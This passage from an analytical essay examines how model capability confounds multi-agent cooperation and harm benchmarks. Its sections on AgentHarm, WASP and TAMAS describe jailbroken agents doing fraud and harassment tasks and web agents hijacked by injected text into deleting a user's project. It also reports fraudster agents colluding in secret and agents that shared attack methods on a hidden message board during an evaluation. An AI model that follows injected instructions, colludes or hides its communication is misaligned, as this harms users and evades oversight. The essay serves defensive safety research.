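Newer models without reasoning also do not cooperate. *CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Flash, Qwen3-30B and the older GPT-4o in four social dilemmas: the Prisoner's Dilemma, a three-player public goods game, the trust game and the traveler's dilemma. In the trust game, an investor decides whether to hand over money and a partner decides whether to share the returns. In the traveler's dilemma, two sellers each pick a price from 2 to 5, and the one with the lower price takes business from the other, so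 each wants to undercut the other slightly.

When the models played each game only once, all the newer ones defected almost every time. Gemini 3 Flash did so whether its reasoning was on or off, which is the cleanest comparison available because the underlying model is the same. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all their models on written-out reasoning, including those that answer without it.

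GPT-4o was the exception. It chose the cooperative action about half of the time, except in the public goods game, where it usually kept its money. Its explanations suggest that part of this cooperation was bad play. In some cases it recognised that one action was better whatever the other player did, and then randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable". A table of cooperation rates would not show this, and GPT-4o would look like the safest of the five models.

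The newer models' defection is hardly better evidence about propensity, because CoopEval instructs every model to maximise its own points. In a dilemma played once, defecting is the correct way to follow that instruction. A model that would cooperate without the instruction therefore gets the same score as one that wouldn't, provided both follow it.

### Why the direction depends on the game

In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the same skill can lower cooperation under one set of rules and raise it under another. Suppose each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 point if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0.

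| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| You cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| You defect | 5 | 1 |

Defecting earns 5 instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector, so it is always the better single move. A player that wants points and understands the payoffs will defect.

Now suppose that after every round there is a probability δ that the same two players meet again. The other player cooperates until you defect, and after that it defects for good. Game theorists call this strategy grim trigger. If you always cooperate, you can expect

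3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ).

If you defect at once, you get 5 in this round. From then on the other player defects, and the best you can do is defect too, for 1 point a round. You can expect

5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ).

Cooperating is at least as good when 3/(1 − δ) ≥ 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Multiplying both sides by 1 − δ gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4δ, so the condition is

δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

With an 80% chance of another round, cooperation earns 15 points on average and defection 9. With a 30% chance, cooperation earns about 4.3 and defection about 5.4.

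A better reasoner may therefore defect in the single game and cooperate in the repeated one, with the same goal in both. It may still defect in the repeated game, because the best strategy depends on the partner. Defecting is the best reply both to a player that always defects and to one that always cooperates. Tewolde and colleagues prove a general version of the grim-trigger result and point out that universal defection is also an equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain by changing strategy alone.

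A hypothetical example shows how large the effect on a score could be. Suppose a model chooses moves only to maximize its own points. It finds the best move with probability p and otherwise chooses by coin toss. In the single game, it cooperates (1 − p)/2 of the time. In the first round of the repeated game, against grim trigger and with δ above 0.5, it cooperates (1 + p)/2 of the time.

If the next version of the model raises p from 0.2 to 0.8 but is just as selfish, cooperation falls from 40% to 10% in the single game and rises from 60% to 90% in the repeated one. Both changes in benchmark scores would come from the capability confound, whose sign depends on the rules of the game.

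### Changing the rules

CoopEval tests this idea with real models by adding a mechanism, a change to the rules that can make cooperation the better choice even for a selfish player.

Under repetition, the same players have an 80% chance of meeting again and can see the last three rounds. Under reputation, each player gets a new partner every round and sees that partner's record. A fuller version also includes the records of the partner's earlier partners. Under mediation, a player may hand its decision to a mediator that follows a published rule, such as cooperating if everyone has delegated and defecting otherwise. Under contracts, the players agree in advance on payments that depend on each player's actions, such as compensation from anyone who defects. The models write the proposals for mediation and contracts themselves and vote on which to use.

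Tewolde and colleagues rescaled the points so that 0 is what players earn when everyone defects and 1 is what they earn when everyone cooperates. The models scored 0.07 in games played once, 0.23 with the fuller version of reputation, 0.32 with the simpler version, 0.59 with repetition, 0.70 with mediation and 0.80 with contracts. The models and their instructions to maximise points were the same throughout. The models most often justified their choices by their own gain and the search for an equilibrium, so they were mostly cooperating for selfish reasons.

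Tewolde and colleagues also simulated users gradually moving to whichever models earned the most. In games played once, the average fell to 0.02 as more cooperative models such as GPT-4o lost their users. Under repetition, mediation and contracts, it rose to at least 0.99. Each model's behaviour stayed fixed and only its share of the population changed, so the rules determined whether the more cooperative models succeeded.

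Other results are harder to explain if the models calculate their interests correctly. In games with reputation, they cooperated less with a partner that had just cooperated than with one with no record. They also scored higher when another round was less likely, although a shorter future should weaken the incentive to cooperate. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with the simpler kind of reputation, the average payoff was 1.54 points when the chance of another round was 70% and 1.32 when it was 90%.

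Under repetition, the chance of another round made no consistent difference, but this doesn't show that the models ignored it. CoopEval's Prisoner's Dilemma has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0, so the threshold for sustaining cooperation is a (3 − 2)/(3 − 1) = 0.5 chance of another round. CoopEval tested only 0.7, 0.8 and 0.9. Testing whether models respond to the threshold would require running the game both above and below it.

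### Whether the mechanisms favour stronger models

If cooperation under these mechanisms takes skill, stronger models should benefit more from them. The table shows what each model earned on the rescaled measure, averaged over all its partners. Tewolde and colleagues treat GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B as the less capable models.

| Mechanism | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash, reasoning | Gemini 3 Flash, no reasoning | Qwen3-30B | GPT-4o |
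|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.14 | 0.09 | 0.13 | 0.09 | −0.13 |
| Repetition | 0.62 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Reputation, simpler | 0.38 | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.34 |
| Reputation, fuller | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.32 | 0.26 |
| Mediation | 0.86 | 0.76 | 0.87 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.24 |
| Contracts | 0.56 | 0.83 | 1.06 | 1.14 | 0.78 | 0.45 |

Mediation does help the stronger models more. It raised their earnings by 0.72 on average compared with the game without a mechanism, and those of the two weaker models by 0.43. A likely reason is that GPT-4o and Qwen3-30B often failed to delegate to the mediator that had won the vote, even when delegating was in their interest.

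Repetition gave the stronger models no extra advantage. It raised their earnings by 0.50 and those of the two weaker models by 0.54. All the stronger models earned more than the weaker ones under repetition, but they were already ahead without any mechanism, partly because others exploited GPT-4o. The simpler kind of reputation helped the weaker models more, raising their earnings by 0.39, compared with 0.18 for the stronger models.

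Contracts added 0.78 for the stronger models and 0.64 for the weaker ones, but earnings are a poor measure of cooperation here. Gemini's scores above 1 mean that it earned more than it would have if all the models had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues judge that Claude earned less than Qwen3-30B because it was sometimes too nice to models that defected.

The table therefore supports a link between capability and benefit for mediation, gives some support for contracts, and gives none for repetition or reputation. It covers only five models, and a model's earnings depend on its partners' conduct as well as its own. A better test would compare cooperation rates with an independent capability score.

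### Results by model and by game

GT-HarmBench covers more models and more kinds of game. In it, Cobben and colleagues found no clear relationship between the usual indicators of capability and how often a model reached the best joint outcome. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, where a pair succeeds only if both players cooperate, Claude 4.5 Opus succeeded in 98% of scenarios and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%.

Comparing models from the same developer also shows no consistent relationship between capability and cooperation. Opus cooperated more than the smaller Claude 4.5 Sonnet (98% against 75%), and Llama 3.3 70B more than Llama 3.2 3B (84% against 77%). At Google and Qwen, the smaller model cooperated more, with Gemini 3 Flash at 18% against 9% for Gemini 3 Pro, and Qwen3 8B at 27% against 13% for Qwen3 30B. GPT-4o, at 79%, cooperated more than all four GPT-5 models. These differences between developers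 are much easier to explain by how each one trains its models than by capability.

The other games pose different problems. In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each wants the other to swerve, but if neither does, they crash. In the Stag Hunt, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but a hunter whose partner doesn't turn up would have been better off catching a hare alone. In the Battle of the Sexes, both players want to end up in the same place, but each prefers a different one.

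Cobben and colleagues also measured task competence by testing how often twelve of the fifteen models could identify which game a scenario described. The last column of the table gives the rank correlation between this measure and the results for each game, which shows whether models that identify the games better also do better in them. These coefficients are calculated from the published scores, because Cobben and colleagues do not report them.

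| Game | Average success | Best | Worst | Correlation with identifying games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 47% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 98% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 2% | −0.37 |
| Stag Hunt | 57% | Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3 8B, 85% | Grok 4.1 Fast, 20% | −0.12 |
| Chicken | 77% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 92% | Qwen3 8B, 36% | 0.66 |
| Battle of the Sexes | 47% | Claude 4.5 Opus, 68% | GPT-5 Nano, 23% | 0.71 |
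| Coordination | 80% | Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 3 Pro, 92% | Qwen3 30B, 50% | 0.73 |

Much as the theory predicts, models that understand games better do better where the players mainly have to match each other or avoid a crash, and somewhat worse where each player gains by defecting. The Stag Hunt is the exception. Understanding ought to help there, because both players do best when both hunt the stag, but GPT-5.2 identified 96% of the games and reached the best outcome in only 31% of the Stag Hunts. It may have assigned a low probability to its partner hunting the stag.

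With twelve models, a coefficient of −0.37 could easily be due to chance, and it shrinks to −0.23 without Llama 3.2 3B. That model identified 11% of the games, which is worse than guessing among six, but its pairs cooperated in 77% of the Prisoner's Dilemmas, probably without identifying the incentive to defect.

GT-HarmBench and CoopEval both tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2. GT-HarmBench presents its Prisoner's Dilemmas as stories about situations such as arms races and clinical trials, and Claude pairs cooperated in 75% of them and GPT pairs in 59%. CoopEval gave the models only the payoffs and told them to maximise points, and both defected. Each model's capability was the same in both studies, so it can't explain the difference.

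### A gain that the score hides

Supporters of this view have good reason to say that a better cooperation score need not come from capability. But a score that doesn't rise with capability can still be confounded by it, because capability can push the score down and hide a real improvement in propensity.

The invented model from the earlier example can show this with one addition. Suppose that it cooperates out of regard for the group with probability w, whatever the game, and otherwise behaves as the selfish model did. In the single game it cooperates at the rate

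w + (1 − w)(1 − p)/2.

The old version has w = 0.1 and p = 0.2, so it cooperates 46% of the time. Safety training then raises w to 0.3, while general training raises p to 0.8. The new version cooperates 37% of the time. Someone comparing only the two scores could conclude that the safety training had failed.

Running the repeated game as well would correct the mistake. The rate in that game is w + (1 − w)(1 + p)/2, which rises from 64% for the old version to 93% for the new one. Adding the two games' formulas cancels p and leaves 1 + w. The old version's rates sum to 1.10 and the new version's to 1.30, which recovers the exact values of w, 0.10 and 0.30.

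Real models will not fit this description exactly. Working out the best move is harder in the repeated game, so p would differ between the two games, and a model that misunderstands a game may not choose at random. But a developer who reports both versions at least shows the direction of capability's effect. Greater skill at earning points for itself is enough to explain why a model cooperates more in the repeated game and less in the single one, but not why it cooperates more in both.

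## The view that competence is part of safety

There is a case for leaving a model's skill in its safety score, even though playing a game under two sets of rules can help to separate skill from willingness to cooperate. Agents that cannot communicate, keep commitments or plan together can cause harm whatever their intentions. Anyone deciding whether to rely on such a group needs to know how much harm it will do, and a score with competence subtracted doesn't measure that.

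### Failures without a motive

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, sort multi-agent failures by the agents' goals and by whether people want the agents to cooperate. Miscoordination occurs when agents with the same goal fail to achieve it together. Conflict occurs when agents with different goals fail to cooperate. Collusion occurs when agents cooperate although people want them to compete, for example as sellers in a market.

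Their definition of miscoordination requires the agents to have the same goal. Two agents competing for a prize that only one can win don't meet this requirement, but members of a team that wins or loses together do. A bad result in such a team suggests that its members lacked skill, information or shared conventions.

Hammond and colleagues demonstrated this with an emergency vehicle in simulated traffic. A vision model described the road to two copies of GPT-3.5, which decided how to make way. The researchers had trained one copy on American rules, which tell drivers to pull over to the right, and the other on Indian rules, which tell them to pull over to the left. The specialised pair failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, while models without the extra training failed in 2 of 40. GPT-3.5 is long out of date, so these rates don't show how often current systems would fail. But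 each copy had learned a good rule, and testing it with copies of itself would probably have revealed no problem. The resulting delay is as dangerous for a patient in an ambulance as one caused by selfish drivers.

*Institutional AI* (2026), a proposal for governing groups of agents, calls miscoordination a "proper failure" because the agents do not reach their own objectives. Shared conventions, communication standards and better error handling can therefore help prevent it. In conflict and collusion, however, agents may be pursuing their objectives effectively.

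### The skills that cooperation takes

*Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes et al., 2020) groups the skills needed for cooperation under understanding, communication, commitment and institutions. In its driving examples, a self-driving car has to understand whether a pedestrian looking at a phone has noticed it, recognise a police officer's wave, and warn the cars behind it about debris on the road.

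Commitment matters when a driver wants to cross several lanes of busy traffic. Another driver may be willing to make room, but only if the first driver will keep moving and not stay in the gap. If the first driver can't credibly promise this, they don't get across, even if they would have kept their word. Institutions such as congestion charges can make a population of drivers better off in ways no single driver can arrange.

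A self-driving car designed to be considerate may still hit someone if it misreads a traffic officer's wave. A driving examiner would fail a learner who ran a red light, even if he was more courteous than other drivers with equally poor eyesight.

### Alignment and capability in delegation games

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024) express this view mathematically in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*. In a delegation game, several people each hand their decisions to their own agent, and the agents then interact. An agent may fail to do what its person wants, or the agents may fail to work well together. Either failure can come from low alignment (how similar the parties' preferences are) or low capability (how well they satisfy those preferences).

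In Sourbut and colleagues' example, two self-driving cars choose between an autobahn and a beachfront road. The table shows one car's payoff.

| | Other car takes the autobahn | Other car takes the beachfront |
|---|---|---|
| This car takes the autobahn | 3 | 6 |
| This car takes the beachfront | 2 | 0 |

The autobahn is the better choice whatever the other car does, so two self-interested cars both take it and get 3 points each. If they split up, one gets 6 and the other 2, for an average of 4. That is the highest average available, and each car could get it by taking turns over many trips.

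Sourbut and colleagues define four measures, each running from 0 to 1.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Individual alignment | How similar an agent's preferences are to those of its own person | 1 if the passenger has the same payoffs as the car; 0.18 if the passenger's payoffs for the two roads are the other way round |
| Individual capability | How much of what an agent could gain by its own choice it does gain, given what the others do | 0.5 for a car that tosses a coin while the other is on the autobahn |
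| Collective alignment | How similar the agents' preferences are to those of the group as a whole | 0.35, because each car wants the autobahn to itself |
| Collective capability | How much of the gap between self-interested play and the best joint result the agents close | 0 if both always take the autobahn; 1 if they take turns |

The alignment figures are worked out here with the distance measure from Sourbut and colleagues' experiments. Multiplying all of an agent's payoffs by ten, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change its preferences. Sourbut and colleagues therefore standardise the payoffs first, by subtracting their average and dividing by their overall size. Individual alignment is then

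1 − ½ × (distance between the person's and the agent's standardised payoffs).

Individual capability is 1 − ε, where ε is the share of the attainable gain that the agent misses. The coin-tossing car can get a payoff of 2 or 3 and averages 2.5, so it gets half of the attainable gain.

To see how capability affects people, suppose that each passenger has exactly the same payoffs as the car. Let w* be the best average payoff the group could reach and w₀ the average in the worst equilibrium. Let w_ε be the worst average that can result when the agents make individual errors of size ε, and CC their collective capability. Sourbut and colleagues' main theorem then reduces to

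passengers' average loss ≤ (w₀ − w_ε) + (1 − CC)(w* − w₀).

The first term is the loss from individual errors, and the second is the loss from failing to cooperate. With no individual errors, the cars' passengers each lose at most (1 − CC)(4 − 3), which is one point if the cars don't cooperate at all. The full theorem adds a term for agents whose preferences differ from their person's, and another for agents that give the wrong weights to the people's interests.

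Agents that are perfectly loyal, make no individual errors, and have almost the same interests can still lose nearly everything. Sourbut and colleagues prove this in general, and a larger version of the traveler's dilemma shows how it can happen. Two players each name a price from 2 to 100. Both receive the lower price, and whoever named it also takes 2 from the other. If both name 100, they get 100 each. But a player who names 99 against 100 gets 101, the best reply to 99 is 98, and so on down to 2. The only equilibrium gives the players 2 each, even though their collective alignment is about 0.9.

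This example supports giving credit for the ability to reach and keep agreements, but not for capability in general, since two players who never thought of undercutting each other would get 100 each.

Individual competence can still matter a lot. If a job requires ten agents to all succeed, and each does so 95% of the time, independently of the others, the group succeeds only about 60% of the time. Sourbut and colleagues prove that in some games a tiny individual error can change the outcome from ideal to almost the worst possible, though they add that small errors do less damage in many games.

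In Sourbut and colleagues' simulations of random games with about ten outcomes, raising any of the four measures raised people's average welfare, but alignment had more effect than capability. They attribute this difference to the ease of coordinating in such small games. How much competence matters among real agents remains an empirical question.

### Confounder or mediator

Whether to adjust for capability depends on which effect someone wants to measure. A confounder distorts a comparison, whereas a mediator is a step through which the cause produces the outcome.

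Suppose a drug prevents strokes by lowering blood pressure. A researcher who compared only treated and untreated patients with the same blood pressure would find little benefit, because the comparison leaves out the way the drug works.

For a company choosing between models, task competence is a mediator, because general capability raises task competence, which in turn improves the group's outcome. Suppose a model is willing to cooperate 60% of the time and able to do so 50% of the time, so that it cooperates 30% of the time. A more capable version is equally willing but able to cooperate 90% of the time, so it cooperates 54% of the time. Adjusting for competence removes this difference, but the company would still get the extra cooperation from the more capable version.

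General capability becomes a confounder if the developer wants to know whether safety training helped. Suppose the new version had both safety training and more general training. The general training would raise the score even if the safety training did nothing, so the developer has to separate the two effects.

Adjusting safety scores for task competence may be a mistake. For example, safety training might teach agents to announce which side of the road they will pull over to. This training works by making them better at coordinating, so adjusting for that skill would remove the benefit from their scores. Adjusting for general capability would preserve it, as long as the training didn't change general capability.

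### Different questions need different numbers

People use safety scores to predict how a system will behave in use, judge a safety method, and compare how inclined different models are to cooperate, but no single score is suited to all three purposes.

| Question | Number needed | What to do about capability |
|---|---|---|
| Will this system behave safely in use? | The rate of harm or failure when the whole group runs under realistic conditions | Leave it in |
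| Did this safety method help? | The difference between results with and without the method on the same model | Hold general capability fixed |
| Is this model more inclined to cooperate than that one? | How often each model cooperates when it is able either to cooperate or not to | Remove differences in task competence |

In Yadav and colleagues' joint-output test, GPT-4.1-mini usually failed to submit tasks that were ready. Suppose a developer adds a program that submits finished tasks automatically. The group would complete more work, so its operator could rely on it more. A comparison with and without the program would show that the program helped. But the model would be no more inclined to share information than before, so the developer couldn't cite the higher score as evidence of a greater inclination to share.

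Comparisons on a fixed model are hard to preserve. Ren and colleagues say that researchers who study the detection of unfamiliar inputs often hold the model constant. In research on robustness to corrupted inputs, early metrics controlled for capability, but later work drifted towards tests more closely tied to it. A benchmark built to judge a method can therefore end up being used to rank models.

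### The reply from differential progress

Ren and colleagues agree that more capable systems are less likely to cause accidents. But their argument against safetywashing also applies to coordination if larger models will coordinate better anyway. In that case, the improvement need not be counted as progress on safety.

Hammond and colleagues concede part of this. They describe miscoordination as mainly a near-term risk and expect general improvements in communication and in reasoning about others to reduce it. But they add that greater capability may make conflict and collusion worse, because in those cases the agents' objectives work against the outcome people want. For example, a capable assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes and let its user decide later, which would serve the user well but leave the restaurants full for everyone else.

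Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that agents can use cooperative skills to do harm. An agent that understands others can find their weaknesses, and the ability to make credible promises also lets it make credible threats. If it learns to send messages that others believe, it can also deceive them. Even when agents do cooperate, they can harm outsiders, as when bidders in an auction collude.

Dafoe and colleagues nevertheless propose that large and widely shared gains in cooperative skill tend to do more good than harm. Cooperation by definition helps those who take part, while harm to outsiders is a side effect. If everyone also becomes better at coercion, the gains in coercion may largely cancel out, much as two chess players who both train keep roughly the same chances against each other. They also argue from history that larger cooperative groups seem to have done better than smaller parasitic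 ones.

The argument that capability gains cancel out depends on those gains being widely shared. If only one company's agents become much better at bargaining and deception, nothing offsets their advantage. Dafoe and colleagues acknowledge that the argument works best for coercion that only transfers wealth. For destructive abilities they rely on deterrence, which is less reassuring because a single failure can be catastrophic. The historical argument is also limited because we can learn little from the groups that survived about the people they harmed along the way.

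The reply from differential progress also has a weak point, because it assumes that general capability will bring the skill in question. In Yadav and colleagues' test, more capable models were not reliably better at working together. A driver, however intelligent, cannot deduce which side a stranger has learned to pull over to. It has to ask or already share a convention, and in an emergency there may be no time to ask. A method that gives agents reliable conventions could count as differential progress by Ren and colleagues' standard, even though it improves competence.

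Waiting for better models also doesn't help someone who has to run today's system. The possibility that next year's model will coordinate better is a reason not to credit a safety team for the improvement, but it doesn't make this year's failures less harmful.

Some skills may help cooperation more than they help coercion. Dafoe and colleagues suggest that one may be cheap talk, meaning non-binding messages that don't directly affect payoffs, since an agent can ignore a channel that doesn't benefit it. They also suggest that contracts between several parties may be safer than the ability to make unilateral commitments, which is useful for making threats. The essay *Cooperative AI* argues that others are already developing the dangerous skills, so the field should study them and promote their beneficial uses over their harmful ones. The Cooperative AI Foundation is seeking research on whether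 this is possible.

### Measuring agents instead of games

In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, the Cooperative AI Foundation proposes measuring the properties of agents and relying less on simple games. Models have probably met the Prisoner's Dilemma many times in their training data, and rewording the game can change what they do even when the game itself stays the same. They may also recognise an artificial scenario as a test and behave differently.

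Under the proposal, researchers would find out how a given property affects the outcome when agents interact, and separately measure how much of that property an agent has. The Foundation cites GovSim's universalization experiment as an example of the first, and tests of how well language models reason about decisions as an example of the second.

The Foundation's list of properties includes both abilities and inclinations. Credibility is the ability to make others believe a true statement, for instance by giving up an option. Trustworthiness includes keeping a commitment even when doing so puts the agent at a disadvantage. The list also includes altruism, spite, understanding of other agents, compliance with norms and the ability to find equilibria. The Foundation doesn't label each property good or bad, because its effect depends on the agent's other properties and on where people use the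 agent.

Testing one property with many different tasks should make it easier to separate an inclination from general reasoning, and to see how the inclination changes as models become more capable. This approach is better for comparing models than for predicting how a system will behave in use. The Foundation itself worries that overlooking or badly defining an important property could undermine earlier results.

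Sourbut and colleagues show that individual and collective capability can vary independently in delegation games, so watching agents act alone doesn't reveal how well they will act together. Their method of estimating capability needs observations of agents acting alone and together. It also assumes that the observer knows the agents' payoffs, which nobody can read directly from a language model.

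The Foundation would keep simulations to test predictions made from agents' properties. Its list of properties includes the assumptions an agent makes about strangers. A researcher could therefore find out which way each driver expects others to pull over, predict that the American and Indian rules will clash, and then test the prediction by simulating both drivers on the same road.

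## Whether a low harm score shows restraint or inability

As in the example of the two invented fraud models, a lack of ability can look like good behaviour when a benchmark counts harm. To judge whether a good score will last, it helps to split the harm rate in two:

harm rate = attempt rate × completion rate,

where the completion rate is the share of attempts that succeed. This is true by definition, whether or not the two rates are related.

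Suppose model A attempts a harmful task 80% of the time and completes 25% of its attempts, for a harm rate of 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20. Model B attempts the task 30% of the time and completes 90% of its attempts, for a harm rate of 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.27. Model A attempts the task more often but scores as safer because most of its attempts fail.

A does less harm for now. But if its completion rate rises above about 34% and it stays as willing, it becomes more harmful than B. At B's completion rate, A's harm rate would be 0.72. An operator could raise A's completion rate without changing the model, for instance by giving it better tools or more time.

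### How AgentHarm scores a failed attempt

*AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2024) tests single agents on openly malicious tasks with simulated tools. The 110 basic tasks cover eleven kinds of harm, including fraud and harassment, and each requires two to eight tools. The harm score is the average share of a task's grading criteria that the agent meets, such as calling the right tools in the right order.

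An agent that refuses at the outset scores 0, and so does one that accepts the task and gets every step wrong. The scoring program records refusals separately, but *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) points out that this record does not affect the score.

Andriushchenko and colleagues built the test to find out whether a jailbroken agent can still do damage. The rule suits that purpose, because a jailbreak that produces only incoherent actions is less worrying than one that leads to a completed crime. The rule becomes a flaw when someone uses the harm score to compare how willing different models are to do harm.

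The table shows three pairs of models. In each pair, the model that refused less often also had the lower harm score. The last column gives each model's score on harmless versions of the same tasks, without a jailbreak.

| Model | Jailbreak | Refusals | Harm score when not refusing | Overall harm score | Harmless tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | No | 75.5% | 29.3% | 7.4% | 39.7% |
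| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | No | 85.2% | 91.0% | 13.5% | 82.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | No | 0.8% | 62.7% | 62.2% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | No | 22.0% | 77.5% | 62.5% | 79.9% |
| Llama-3.1 8B | Yes | 33.3% | 39.1% | 27.5% | 42.7% |
| Claude 3 Opus | Yes | 41.7% | 77.1% | 45.7% | 66.8% |

Gemini 1.0 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet are a real example of models A and B. Gemini accepted 24.5% of the harmful tasks and Claude accepted 14.8%, but Claude's harm score was nearly twice as high because it did much better on the tasks it accepted. Gemini also did badly on the harmless tasks, which suggests that it lacked skill.

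GPT-3.5 Turbo refused almost nothing and still scored about the same as GPT-4o mini, and its errors don't look like reluctance. When Andriushchenko and colleagues compared its logs with GPT-4o's, they found that GPT-3.5 Turbo more often invented the details a tool needed. It also called several tools at once when one depended on another's result, and sometimes wrote to one person when the task required several.

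Some failures do reflect restraint. GPT-4o sometimes accepted a task and then did a harmless version of it, such as writing a post that discouraged self-harm when the user had asked for one encouraging it. A model's score when not refusing also depends on which tasks it accepts. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 91.0% on the few tasks it didn't refuse, which may have been easier than the rest. Under a jailbreak, it refused only 16.7% of tasks, and its score on the others fell to 81.9%.

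A weak model's low harm score can come from refusals rather than inability. Among the 18 models that Wang and colleagues compared, Llama-3.1 8B had the safest score on AgentHarm and the second-lowest score on GPQA, a test of difficult science questions. When Andriushchenko and colleagues tested the same model on AgentHarm without a jailbreak, it refused 93.9% of the tasks, so refusals explain most of its low harm score in that test.

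One advantage of inability over restraint is that a jailbreak cannot remove it. The jailbreak raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's harm score from 13.5% to 68.7%, but Gemini 1.0 Pro's only from 7.4% to 23.3%. An operator who expects jailbreaks could reasonably prefer the weaker model, as long as it can do the operator's work and nobody upgrades it.

### Diverted agents and completed attacks

The web-agent benchmark *WASP* (Evtimov, Zharmagambetov and colleagues, 2025) measures separately whether agents attempt an attacker's goal and whether they complete it. Agents were given simple tasks on working copies of a discussion forum and a code-sharing site, where an attacker had posted text meant to redirect them to another goal, such as deleting the user's project. The attacker could post like any other user but couldn't alter the site itself.

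A language model read each agent's reasoning and actions and judged whether the attack had diverted the agent from its errand. A separate program checked whether the attacker's goal had been achieved by the end. The table gives results for four of the agents, each run on 84 tests. A defensive prompt is an added instruction not to obey text found on web pages.

| Agent | Diverted | Attack completed | User's errand completed |
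|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 85.7% | 16.7% | 70.2% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 53.6% | 0% | 29.8% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, defensive prompt | 50.0% | 3.6% | 71.4% |
| GPT-4o, defensive prompt | 16.7% | 0% | 86.9% |

Neither GPT-4o-mini nor GPT-4o completed any attack, but the attacks diverted GPT-4o-mini in 45 tests and GPT-4o in only 14. GPT-4o-mini also failed most of the errands, so its lack of completed attacks is poor evidence that it resists them. The two agents used different software to control the browser, which may account for part of the difference.

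Evtimov and colleagues call this protection "security through incompetence". They found that attackers diverted o1 more often than any other agent, and that o1 was also the best at finishing what the attacker wanted. They expect hijacking to become more effective as agents improve.

Incompetence doesn't fully explain the gap between diversion and completion. The researchers reviewed GPT-4o's actions by hand and found that after a diversion it sometimes clicked on irrelevant parts of the page and sometimes went back to the user's task. It may have gone back out of restraint, or because it lost track of the attacker's instructions.

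An agent that is diverted may be gullible rather than willing to do harm, because the attacker's text presents the extra step as necessary for the errand. Still, the diversion rate is a better guide than the completion rate to what would happen if the agent became more skilful.

For that reason, a developer testing a defence may prefer to count every diversion as a successful attack, so that the defence gets no credit when agents start to follow the attacker but fail to complete the attack. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) does this in a test of PRUDENTIA, a defence for agents that use tools. Without PRUDENTIA, attacks on the forum succeeded between 36.1% and 61.1% of the time, depending on the model, and attacks on the code site between 14.6% and 29.2%. With it, none succeeded. The defended agents also completed more of their ordinary tasks overall, so PRUDENTIA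 did not stop the attacks by making the agents useless.

### Harm that takes several agents

Inability can hide a lack of restraint even more when a harm requires a group. Suppose four agents must each complete their part, and their chances of success are independent. If each agent succeeds 50% of the time, the group succeeds about 6% of the time (0.5⁴). If each succeeds 90% of the time, the group succeeds about 66% of the time (0.9⁴). Making each agent 1.8 times as likely to succeed therefore makes the group more than ten times as likely to succeed.

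Now suppose the group makes a single decision about whether to attempt the harm. Four copies of model A, with its 80% attempt rate and 25% completion rate, would do harm 0.8 × 0.25⁴ of the time, or about 0.3%. Four copies of model B would do harm 0.3 × 0.9⁴ of the time, or about 20%. A's group looks almost perfectly safe even though it attempts the harm 80% of the time. If an upgrade raised A's completion rate to 90%, its group's harm rate would rise from 0.3% to 52%.

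Real agents are unlikely to be independent. Copies of one model may all get stuck at the same step, or one may find a solution and pass it on to the others. In the extreme case, where all four succeed or fail together, the group of weak agents succeeds 50% of the time instead of 6%. A group with a 6.25% chance per attempt has a 72% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty independent attempts. If the harm needs only one of the four agents to succeed, the weak group causes it 94% of the time on the first attempt.

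TAMAS, the benchmark of attacks on teams of agents, includes attacks in which corrupted agents work together towards a harmful goal. Kavathekar and colleagues sort the outcomes into immediate refusals, delayed refusals, failed attempts and successful attacks. In teams where a central agent directs the work, these joint attacks succeeded in only 2% to 12% of runs, depending on the model. But none of the ten models refused, so every other run was a failed attempt.

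The researchers found that in several cases one corrupted agent completed its part and the other did not, as expected from the calculation. Some attempts may also have failed because the uncorrupted agents interfered, which would be a real strength of the team. The four categories don't distinguish this interference from incompetence in the corrupted agents.

If agents score well on safety only because they are unable to cause harm, the score can stop being valid when they start to help one another. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) reports that the agents shared attack methods through a hidden message board and may have succeeded where they would otherwise have failed.

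### Fraud on a simulated social platform

*When AI Agents Collude Online* tabulates capability against harm for groups of agents. Qibing Ren and colleagues based the simulation on 28 common kinds of fraud. Ten fraudsters begin with ready-made posts, try to win users' trust in private messages, and finally ask for money. They can use only the platform's ordinary functions, but they recognise one another's posts and can confer in secret. In the main experiment, the hundred ordinary users run on Qwen-2.5-32B.

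The safety score, one minus the share of users defrauded, reflects harm to the whole population. A second measure is the share of private conversations between a fraudster and a user that end in fraud. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 had similar rates on this second measure, 64.0% and 60.2%, but Claude defrauded 17% of all users and DeepSeek-R1 defrauded 41%. DeepSeek-R1 was unusually active in public, where it amplified its accomplices' posts, so its frauds reached more people.

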